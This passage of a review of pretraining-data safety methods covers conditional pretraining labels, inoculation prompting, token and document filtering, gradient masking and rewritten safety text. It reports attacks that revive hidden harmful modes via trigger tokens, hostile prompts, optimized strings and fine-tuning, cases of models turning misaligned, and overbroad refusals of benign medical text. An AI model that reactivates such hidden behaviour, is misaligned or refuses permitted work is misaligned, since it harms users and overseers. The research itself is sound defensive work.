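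Replacing each domain name with a random string left the benchmark average unchanged, so the efficiency gain comes from grouping documents, not from what the names mean. The labels' level of detail matters more. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that detailed labels let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match one trained ordinarily on 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. A good-or-bad token is about as coarse as a label can be, so we should not expect it to speed up learning. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) finds that training perplexity falls faster with web addresses than without.

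A model can become dependent on its labels. When Gao and colleagues skipped the cooldown, the average score without a label fell to 50.3. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) also finds that, in experiments on artificial grammars, models trained with labels were worse at working out from a short prompt what kind of text they were in. The cooldown mostly solves this problem but creates one for safety. If its unlabelled text contains threats at the usual rate, the model learns to write them at that rate whenever the label is missing. Filtering the cooldown text would avoid that.

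### The bad label still works

The most obvious objection to conditional pretraining is that the model learns a harmful mode and keeps it. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can trigger that mode by typing the bad token. The method therefore doesn't make the model "safer" in the third sense, the absence of dangerous knowledge.

One reply is to keep control of the token. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, assume that users reach the model only through a company's servers. They continued pretraining existing assistants on biology papers, with a special token before each hazardous sentence. Then they fine-tuned the models on hazardous questions, each paired once with a refusal and once with the special token followed by the real answer.

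The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The hazardous questions are multiple-choice and refusals count as wrong, so scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing.

| Training | Hazardous biology | Benign knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Refusals only | 1.9 | 47.9 |
| Refusals and marked answers | 17.9 | 74.2 |

The last two rows differ in whether the model also learned the answers it had to refuse. Learning them made its refusals far more selective. When Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data, models that retained more hazardous knowledge also refused more selectively (a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs). Typing the special token into a question didn't reduce refusals. The model refused 86.3% of hazardous questions without the token and 88.8% with it, perhaps because the token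 had always come directly before the answer in fine-tuning. Someone who stole the weights could put the token in that position, but Lee and colleagues leave that attacker out of their threat model.

Another reply is to delete the token before release. Africa and Holmes (2026) tried this in fine-tuning in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. They taught a frozen model a new word for a bad trait, such as giving reckless advice. They then fine-tuned the model on examples of the trait, with that word as the system prompt, and removed the word from the vocabulary. A Qwen model fine-tuned on reckless sports advice with an ordinary English label gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when a user typed the label back in. When the model was fine-tuned with the deleted word instead, typing the English description produced misaligned answers 0.1% of the time.

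The trait was still there, however. An attacker with the weights of a Gemma model could find a string of ordinary tokens that revived it nearly as fully as in the model with the English label. The same search was about half as effective on an OLMo model and failed on Qwen. The labelling method also failed on sycophancy and harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that it hides harmful behaviour in a region of inputs that users cannot easily reach, rather than deleting it. A smaller test in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), with a single random seed, found a sharp boundary between inputs that triggered an unwanted trait and inputs that did not. An English instruction with the right reserved token produced the trait at a score of 74.4, while no version without the token scored above 17.3.

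### What the context can override

Even a user who cannot reach the bad token can write a hostile prompt. How much protection the good label then gives follows from the labeller's error rates. Let h be the share of harmful continuations after some context, m the fraction of harmful text that the labeller misses and f the fraction of harmless text that it wrongly flags. For a model that fits the data,

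odds of harm under the good label = h/(1 − h) × m/(1 − f)

With m at 0.1 and f at zero, the good label divides the odds of harm by ten in every context. That reduces a 25% chance of harm to 3.2% and a 60% chance to 13%, but a 99% chance only falls to 91%. There is no such limit on how much a prompt can raise the odds. At the rate Wolf and colleagues estimated for a pretrained model, each hostile sentence multiplies them by about 4.5, so one or two sentences cancel the label. This is one reason red-teaming kept working against the good token, though the calculation assumes that the labeller misses the same fraction of harmful text in every context.

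Evidence from fine-tuning is similar. In inoculation prompting, a method similar to conditional training, a developer adds an instruction to misbehave to the training examples that contain misbehaviour, then drops the instruction at deployment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this can reduce sycophancy, toxicity and cheating on tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that misbehaviour can return even without the instruction. Versions of GPT-4.1 learned to write insecure code under a system prompt that called them malicious and evil. They later gave misaligned answers under system prompts that mentioned neither malice nor code, while the original model did not under the same prompts.

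A model that learns a label before post-training can also misbehave when the label is absent. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of invented documents. The documents described AI systems that misbehave in a "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token, and behave well outside it. After ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice with the token in the system prompt. The table gives misalignment rates without the token.

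| Model and system prompt | Dangerous advice | Other misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No quarantine documents | 49% | 41% |
| Quarantine documents, neutral prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Same, told it is in "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Same, told it is in "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

A single ordinary word removed nearly all of the benefit. The method also did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model, had mixed results at 550 billion, and was no better overall than plain inoculation prompting.

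The most ambitious reply moves the labels out of the text. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model without labels has to infer from the context what kind of document it is generating, so whoever writes the context controls that inference. They built a three-billion-parameter model in which a separate network, the encoder, processes the labels. The main network can use the encoder's output, but nothing in the text can change that output.

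Castillo and colleagues also used much more detailed labels than good and bad. They took 844 labels from another model's internal features. Each label describes something about the next stretch of text and can be on, off or unspecified. During training, they spliced documents together so that the preceding text was little help in predicting what came next and the model had to rely on the labels.

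To test this, the researchers steered models towards 50 concepts and let attackers add text to each request to make the concept disappear. Against one automated attacker, the new model kept 92% of its concept score, while a Qwen model of similar size that received the concept as an instruction kept 26%. A second attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, defeated the steering for 2 of 37 concepts in the new model and 21 of 47 in a Pythia model fine-tuned to follow such instructions. A smaller model with 400 million parameters also beat a matched control trained on the same data, so the advantage does not come only from differences between model families.

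This is the best evidence that a label can withstand a hostile context, but the concepts were general topics and styles, so it is not yet evidence about harm. An attacker who could write directly into the model's internal layers removed most of the steering. In ordinary use, the model predicts its own labels from the text so far, so the context can still partly control the steering unless the developer fixes the labels that matter. Castillo and colleagues expect that exploiting this would require access to the weights. The new model scored slightly below the Pythia model on general benchmarks (35.0 against 38.6 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test), which they attribute to repeating their data nearly ten times.

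### Wrong labels

The labeller can miss harmful text or flag harmless text, and both mistakes matter. Harmful text that it misses is labelled "good", so the model learns to associate that label with harmful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that randomly flipping labels makes the results of filtering substantially worse, but that a weak classifier can still be useful if the developer sets it to flag very aggressively.

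Aggressive flagging wastes less text with labels than with a filter, because the model still learns from whatever the labeller wrongly flags. Suppose the labeller in the running example now catches 99% of the threats, but also flags a fifth of the small talk and half of the good advice. Under the good label, threats fall from 3.2% to 0.4% and advice falls from 12.9% to 8.6%. The share of threats under the bad label also falls, to 59%. A filter would have removed half of the advice, but with labels the model trains on all of it and may use what it learned under either label.

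Korbak and colleagues chose a very strict threshold of this kind, counting a sentence as bad if Detoxify gave it more than about one chance in 1,800 of being toxic. A strict threshold has a drawback when the label also governs refusals. Lee and colleagues warn that marking text too broadly puts the token on benign material, which the model then also refuses.

Richer labels take more computation to produce. Korbak and colleagues expect a small classifier to add little to the computation needed for pretraining. Castillo and colleagues used 5–10% of their computation for labelling, and the share was this low only because they reused the labelled text many times. They estimate that labelling would take about half as much computation as pretraining if they used fresh text throughout.

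### Fine-tuning after labelled pretraining

Post-training data normally carry no labels, so a model might lose what it learned about the labels or stop responding to them. The evidence is mildly reassuring. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, Wikipedia's name still reduced toxicity after a cooldown of 16 billion tokens without labels. The quarantine token still worked after chat training on 200,000 conversations that did not contain it. A developer can also keep the labels in use, as Castillo and colleagues did by including 140 million tokens of steered conversations in their fine-tuning data.

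None of these experiments tests whether a good label keeps suppressing misbehaviour learned in pretraining once the model has had unlabelled post-training. A cooldown uses the same kind of text as pretraining, and Gao and colleagues did not study post-training. The quarantine experiment measured whether a label could contain misbehaviour learned later. Maini and colleagues did attack models after further fine-tuning, but harmfulness tags were one of several changes they made to the pretraining data, so the low attack success rate they report for the full set of changes can't be credited to the tags alone. A direct test would pretrain two models on the same text, one with good and bad labels and one without, give both the same unlabelled post-training, and compare how they respond to attack.

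## Filtering and reweighting the training data

A developer who wants a model to have no harmful mode can remove harmful text from the corpus before training. Filtering removes the documents or tokens that a classifier flags, while reweighting keeps them but makes them count for less. The evidence that these methods work is much stronger for dangerous knowledge than for rude or offensive language.

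### Weights and targets

Give each document x a weight w(x) that does not depend on the model. The weighted log loss is then

−Σ w(x) P(x) log Q(x) = −W Σ P_w(x) log Q(x)

where W = Σ w(x) P(x) and P_w(x) = w(x) P(x)/W. Since W is a constant, minimising this loss is ordinary maximum likelihood with P_w as the target. Reward-weighted regression is the case where w(x) = exp(r(x)/β), and filtering is the case where every weight is 0 or 1. A weight of 3 has the same effect as three copies of the document. In loss truncation, by contrast, the weights depend on the model's own losses, so the target moves during training.

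In the running example, a filter that catches 90% of the threats and raises no false alarms leaves threats at 3.2% of replies. Conditional pretraining gives the same share under the good label, but filtering leaves no bad label that could bring back the threats that the filter removed. If the developer gave flagged text a weight of 0.2 instead of zero, threats would make up 8.5% of replies.

Weights can also apply to single tokens. The best next-token prediction in a context c is then

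Q(v | c) ∝ w(c, v) P(v | c)

Suppose "insert the" is followed by "key" 50% of the time, "catheter" 30% and "coin" 20%. If "catheter" is given a weight of zero, the target becomes 71% "key" and 29% "coin".

If every continuation of a context has a weight of zero, the loss does not constrain the model's output there, so the output depends on what the model learned from other contexts. Removing whole abusive documents has this effect on abusive prefixes. Self-improving pretraining avoids this by keeping the prefixes.

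### Precision, recall and rare text

Recall is the share of harmful text that a filter removes. Precision is the share of the removed text that is harmful. Lowering the classifier's threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

High precision is hard to reach when harmful text is rare. For example, if 1,000 of a million documents are hazardous, a classifier that catches 98% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest removes 980 hazardous documents and 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision is about 9%.

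O'Brien and colleagues accepted low precision in their main filter. They used a language model to extract a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous biology, and removed any document that contained at least two. On a test set where more than a third of the documents were relevant, the blocklist had 98% recall and 44% precision. Its precision was probably much lower on the web corpus, where it removed 8.4% of the documents. When a second classifier reviewed the flagged documents and removed only those it judged more likely hazardous than not, that fell to 0.9%. The list includes "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine", so the blocklist could remove an ordinary article about vaccination.

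Even an accurate filter can miss a lot of hazardous text. If a thousandth of a 500-billion-token corpus is hazardous, a filter with 98% recall leaves 10 million hazardous tokens, or roughly 80 novels' worth. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites research on data poisoning in which the number of malicious samples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. Larger models would then need more accurate filters to get the same protection.

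Document filters miss some unwanted text because it appears in short passages. GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, but it learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. A document filter can remove such passages only by discarding the whole document, which is the main argument for filtering tokens instead.

### Removing medicine token by token

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this argument with medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They wanted models to be bad at medicine but good at everything else, including the neighbouring field of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text and compared three filters:

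- Document filtering drops every document that a classifier labels medical.
- Loss masking keeps medical tokens as context but gives them a weight of zero in the loss.
- Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

No large corpus has every word marked as medical or not, so Rathi and Radford had to create the token labels themselves. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features, and found 600 features that responded to medical content. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so the whole phrase "insert the catheter" could get the label, not just its last word. Running this process over a full corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained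 a classifier with 224 million parameters to predict the labels.

The thresholds were varied so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering left the model better at biology than document filtering did.

The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one 7,000th of the compute. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size. The 7,000-fold figure appears to involve some extrapolation, because compute in such a series grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model would have used only about 900 times as much as the smallest. But the gap between the two methods is far too large for extrapolation to explain.

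After instruction tuning, the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology and about as well on other subjects. Their written answers to health questions were often nonsense, such as the statement that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

An attacker who fine-tunes the model faces a much smaller obstacle than the factor of 7,000 suggests. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text it took to fine-tune each model back to the unfiltered model's loss. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model until its internal representation of the unwanted material is close to random. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while loss masking took 3 times as many and document filtering 1.5 times as many. As models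 grew, the attack needed less compute relative to pretraining against every defence, and the decline was fastest against RMU.

Label errors weakened the filters, and the first few errors did the most damage. Aggressive thresholds can make up for a poor classifier, but they also raised the loss on non-medical text. A strong token classifier trained on the output of a weak one did better than its teacher, while a strong document classifier trained the same way did worse.

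### Removing hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues worked at a larger scale and on a subject closer to the real concern. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens richer in science and instructions. For the filtered models, they repeated a little of the data so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute, even with the most demanding filter.

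The table gives accuracy on the hazardous biology questions, first with all four options shown together and then with the model scoring each option separately. Random guessing would get 25% on both. The last column is the average across four general benchmarks.

| Filter | Options together | Options separate | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
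| Blocklist, with classifier review in the final phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Classifier review throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

Filtering removed essentially all measurable knowledge on the stricter test and about half on the easier one, where a model can still use the wording of the options to guess the answer. The apparent gains on general benchmarks are weak evidence of improvement, because nearly all of the largest gain came from one test, which involves predicting a passage's last word.

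The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning attacks described earlier for more than ten times as long as models with post-training defences. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking stopped models from using hazardous passages supplied in the prompt. Combining the two methods protected against more kinds of attack, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

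This protection is strong only compared with the alternatives. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could run it for longer. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing time, and note that the data and questions they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to produce. Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, writes in a post on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone is not enough for models with public weights, and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution.

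*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic, reports a smaller effect from filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared six kinds of classifier on synthetic documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, but it was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that did almost as well. They then pretrained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one with the filter and one without.

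At the filtering threshold Chen, Tucker and colleagues preferred, accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general knowledge, code or prose. They call this a 33% reduction because the margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model's margin was already small, so the test had little room to show an effect. They leave resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

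Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check on flagged documents slightly raised the model's score on the weapons questions instead of lowering it. The best classifier on synthetic documents was therefore not the best filter for real ones. This could only be discovered through a pretraining run, so evaluating filters takes a lot of compute.

Developers of commercial models have published little about how they filter training data. OpenAI wrote in the model card for its 2025 open-weights model that it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues found that several other developers mentioned such filters, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, attributed the secrecy to competition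 and worries about copyright.

### Knowledge in removable parameters

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of gaps. A hospital or a vaccine laboratory might have good reasons to want the missing knowledge, but a second pretraining run to supply it would be very expensive. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced, offers a way to avoid the second run. In ordinary training, each example can change every parameter. Gradient routing applies masks that control which parameters each example changes, so that knowledge of one subject collects in one part of the network. The developer can then delete that part from some copies of the model and keep it in others.

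Shilov and colleagues refined the method into selective gradient masking. They reserved a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject, which in their largest model was one attention head out of 32 and 64 hidden units out of 4,096. Training then depends on the label:

- Text labelled as the unwanted subject changes only the reserved parameters.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved parameters switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
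- Unlabelled text, which makes up most of the corpus, trains the whole network normally.

At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. This resembles conditional pretraining, except that the developer can delete the bad mode before release. Anyone who steals the weights with the reserved parameters intact still gets the bad mode.

The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the parameters reserved for Spanish, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the remaining parameters. With filtering, all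 of it would have leaked. Once the reserved parameters handle Spanish, new Spanish text mostly changes those parameters, even without a label. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

A second experiment removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same loss on other subjects, selective gradient masking removed more of it than either a filter for biology articles or a stricter filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore the knowledge after masking or the strict filter, 325 after the weaker filter and 50 after RMU. Masking needed 5–6% more compute to reach the same general ability. These models were too small to answer questions about dangerous subjects, so the only evidence is their loss on text.

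Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a larger version, developed with the research company AE Studio. It adds a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Each module can be kept or removed, so one training run yields 16 possible models. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between models with and without the module widened with size. Anthropic has not used the method in any production model and measured success only by next-token prediction. Its researchers warn that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

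The timing of gradient masking also matters. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of an already pretrained model. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on hazardous biology questions after those parts were deleted. Masking keeps new knowledge out of the general parameters but doesn't remove the knowledge already there, so the method needs further steps to do that.

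### Whether harmful text helps later training

Some evidence about model behaviour favours leaving harmful text in the pretraining data. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues, in which filtering out toxic text made models less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. Their own experiment with 4chan posts, described earlier, supports leaving such text in more strongly. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 for the base models and after four kinds of later treatment. Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text.

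| Later treatment | Clean data | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Preference training | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model trained with 4chan data was less toxic in every comparison. The comparison under strong steering is somewhat unfair, because steering damaged that model's general predictions more (its loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.62 to 3.23, compared with 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean model). Weak steering and preference training damaged the two models' predictions about equally. After preference training, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10–15% of the pretraining data, and it rose again at 20%.

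Li and colleagues explain this by how networks store concepts. A network usually has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts have to overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement near 1 means that any attempt to suppress the concept also suppresses another one. In a toy network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was highly entangled, and its entanglement dropped sharply as its share of the data grew. In the real models, simple classifiers reading the internal activity recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately after training with 4chan. That is a small average gain, but it was larger in some attention heads, and steering acts only on the most accurate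 ones.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) found that preference training made GPT-2 less toxic by bypassing the toxic abilities learned in pretraining, without removing them. A simple change then restored the toxic behaviour. A model pretrained on more abusive text may therefore be the better choice for a company to run on its own servers, but the worse one to release for anyone to modify. Li and colleagues attacked their models with hostile prompts, which doesn't show whether modifying the models would restore the toxicity.

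A result from Rathi and Radford seems to suggest the opposite, because removing medical tokens from the training data made it easier to teach a model to refuse health questions. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused new health questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions.

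They attribute this to a difference between the two tasks. A model with no medical training can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words, which is enough for it to refuse. Insults mostly use familiar words, so a model that has seen few insults has no such clue. In support of this, the filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models could refuse all medical questions but probably could not learn to refuse only those about one dangerous branch of medicine.

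The subject matter can't be the whole explanation, however, because the method of removal also mattered within medicine. The model trained with loss masking, which had seen medical words as context, refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering did worst and refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions. The documents that remained presumably contained some medical words, so the model had partly learned them. If so, a partial filter may be worse for later training than either a very thorough one or none.

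O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering works better against precise knowledge than against general propensities, as an earlier section described. They also tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, whose filters had targeted toxic and otherwise harmful text, against fine-tuning attacks. The filtered models did not consistently resist better than the unfiltered ones. This fits their view, since a model can learn to be rude from a few examples but cannot learn virology that way. A developer who accepts this view would filter out hazardous knowledge narrowly and thoroughly, and use another method to shape general behavior.

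### Dialects and mentions of minorities

Filtering often lowers benchmark scores only slightly, as in the coding test by Korbak and colleagues, but even a small average drop can fall mostly on one group of writers.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, made GPT-2 less toxic in four ways, including fine-tuning on comments labelled non-toxic and steering its output with a toxicity classifier during generation. They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets. With one classifier-based method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in what they call White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets containing words for minorities, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

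The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. Stronger detoxification widened this gap, and under the strongest setting of another method, perplexity was almost 400 times as high on African American English. Crowd workers also judged the detoxified models' continuations of African American English to be worse, and in particular more likely to change the subject.

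Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minority groups, so a classifier learns to treat both the dialect and mentions of these groups as signs of toxicity. A pretraining filter built on the same labels would make the same errors, though none of their four methods filtered a pretraining corpus.

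The damage from those errors would depend on the threshold. Suppose a dialect makes up 5% of the harmless text, and a filter wrongly removes 30% of it but only 2% of everything else. The dialect's share falls to 3.6%, which leaves a large model plenty to learn from. If a stricter threshold removed 90% of the dialect and the same 2% of the rest, the share would fall to about 0.5%. The aggressive thresholds that make a weak classifier usable for hazardous science are therefore much riskier in a toxicity filter. A developer can check for this before pretraining by running the filter on harmless text from each dialect and comparing how much it removes.

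## Rewriting harmful text and adding examples of good conduct

Filtering out harmful text leaves a model with fewer examples of how to respond when a harmful subject comes up. A developer can instead rewrite the text but keep its subject, for instance by replacing instructions for a fraud with a description of who the fraud hurts. Training still uses maximum likelihood, but part of the target distribution now comes from text written by a language model.

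### Changing what follows a harmful context

Suppose again that a labeller misses a tenth of the harmful continuations and flags no harmless ones. Filtering out the flagged continuations then leaves the same shares of harmful and harmless text as the good label does in conditional pretraining. If a program instead replaces each flagged continuation with a harmless one, the harmful share falls to a tenth of its original value.

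| Harmful share in the data | After filtering | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| 60% | 13% | 6% |
| 99% | 91% | 9.9% |

The two methods hardly differ in ordinary contexts, but they differ a great deal in very hostile ones, because filtering leaves almost no harmless text there for the model to learn from.

This advantage depends on keeping the context, as self-improving pretraining does when it rewrites only the suffix. If a program rewrites whole documents, abusive openings remain only in the documents the labeller missed, where abuse still follows 99% of the time. A developer who rewrites whole documents therefore also needs text in which a good response follows a harmful opening, such as a harmful request followed by a refusal.

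### Safety Pretraining

Maini and colleagues combined both kinds of text. They first had a GPT-4 model score a sample of web pages for harm, from 0 (safe) to 5, and trained a small classifier on about 10,000 labelled examples. They then scored each document with both this classifier and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and used the higher score because they cared more about catching harmful text than about avoiding false alarms. In one false alarm, a Llama model that they tested as a scorer gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

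They then changed the corpus in four ways:

- A Llama model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 in one of 12 styles, adding context and explaining the risks. A web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens.
- Text with scores of 4 and 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative.
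- The Llama model turned these dialogues into educational articles, so that the moral lessons also appeared outside conversations.
- In unsafe text, a program inserted a warning tag at random positions, amounting to 5% of the text's length.

To measure the effect of the first three changes, Maini and colleagues trained a series of 1.7-billion-parameter models, each with one more change than the last. They gave every model the same safety tuning, then fine-tuned it on harmless school mathematics. The table shows each model's attack success rate after this fine-tuning and its scores on nine capability benchmarks. A dash means that no benchmark scores were published.

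| Pretraining text | Attack success | Benchmark average | Trivia | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the original text | 38.8 | 42.8 | 35.2 | 7.0 |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 34.6 | 5.7 |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6 | 43.5 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| Plus refusals | 25.1 | – | – | – |
| Plus moral education | 20.0 | 42.9 | 33.3 | 4.7 |

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly more compliant than training on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. A five-point difference between two models is modest evidence for this, though it fits the 4chan experiments. Rewritten text lowered the rate by 10.2 points, adding refusals lowered it by 8.5, and moral education lowered it by 5.1. Moral education therefore produced the smallest gain of the three, although Maini and colleagues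 credit it with the largest.

General capability hardly changed. These benchmarks don't show that rewriting helps by keeping facts a filter would discard, which is one argument for it. The filtered model lost almost nothing on trivia, and the models trained with rewritten text scored slightly lower. Benchmarks with more questions about sensitive subjects might give a different result.

### How much the decoder contributes

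The warning tags are meant for a decoding method called SafeBeam. Ordinary beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. At each step, SafeBeam also computes the probability that the warning tag would come next after each candidate. It discards the half of the candidates most likely to be followed by the tag, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

The paper's best-known result, a fall in attack success from 38.8% to about 8%, combines the effects of SafeBeam and the data. The table shows these effects separately.

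| Pretraining and decoding | Base model | After safety tuning | After mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1 | 1.6 | 38.8 |
| Safety pretraining, ordinary decoding | 28.8 | 0.7 | 23.0 |
| Safety pretraining, SafeBeam | 11.6 | 0.0 | 8.3 |

The 11% compliance rate mentioned earlier for the safety-pretrained base model also depends on SafeBeam. With ordinary decoding, the rate was 28.8%. After the mathematics fine-tuning, the changes to the data account for 15.8 points of the improvement and SafeBeam for 14.7. Anyone who downloads the weights can use another decoder, which removes SafeBeam's share of the improvement.

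With ordinary decoding, harmless fine-tuning raised the attack success rate on the safety-pretrained model from 0.7% to 23.0%, although the paper describes safety-pretrained models as having only a marginal increase. The new rate is 80% of the base model's rate, compared with 88% for standard pretraining. Safety tuning therefore wore off almost as completely in the safety-pretrained model, which ended with a lower rate mainly because its base model's rate was lower.

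The tags seem to help only when the decoder uses them. With ordinary decoding, the tagged model's attack success rate was 23.0%, no better than the 20.0% for the model with the first three changes, which apparently had no tags. SafeBeam worked better when the tags were present from pretraining. When Maini and colleagues introduced them only in instruction tuning, attack success after the mathematics fine-tuning was about 30%.

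### When to introduce the changes

Sam and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Safety Pretraining, used the same kinds of text to study when to introduce it. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model had the rewritten text, refusals and tags from the start. Two others trained only on safe text until these were added, after 20% and 60% of the tokens respectively, and a fourth trained only on safe text throughout. The table shows which starting points gave the lowest attack success rates.

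| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. Its training data contained neither harmful subjects nor refusals, so the comparison can't show which omission made it less safe. None of the four models was trained on unaltered web text, so the result also can't show that filtering is worse than leaving the text unaltered.

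SafeBeam probably works best with an early start because it relies on the model's estimate of when a warning tag is due, and more training on tags makes that estimate more reliable. In support of this, a simple classifier applied to the model's last layer separated safe from unsafe text best when tags had been present throughout training. Sam and colleagues conjecture that a delay helps under ordinary sampling because safety text can interfere with learning basic language and facts if it comes too early.

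A later start also means less safety text in total. Sam and colleagues argue that quantity alone can't explain the results, because the models trained on the most safety text were not consistently the safest. But they apparently did only one pretraining run for each starting point, though they repeated the sampling five times, so small differences between the 20% and 60% starts could be due to chance.

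The additions did little harm to capability, and benchmark scores were slightly better on average when the additions began earlier. Models with earlier starts also complied with slightly more harmless requests under ordinary sampling. With SafeBeam, these models refused slightly more harmless requests, but the answers they gave were more often helpful.

### Harmful answers from harmless facts

A model trained only on safe text can still learn enough to give harmful answers. *Beyond Safe Data* tests this with statements about invented drugs, each linking one or two drugs to an outcome. Stating that a drug leads to heart failure counts as acceptable, because a patient might ask about side effects, but naming such a drug to someone who asks how to cause heart failure counts as harmful.

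The researchers pretrained 135-million-parameter models on different versions of this text and then trained them to refuse harmful requests. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. In another attack, the attacker fine-tunes the model on harmless questions about which drug produces a safe effect. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that the models then answered correctly.

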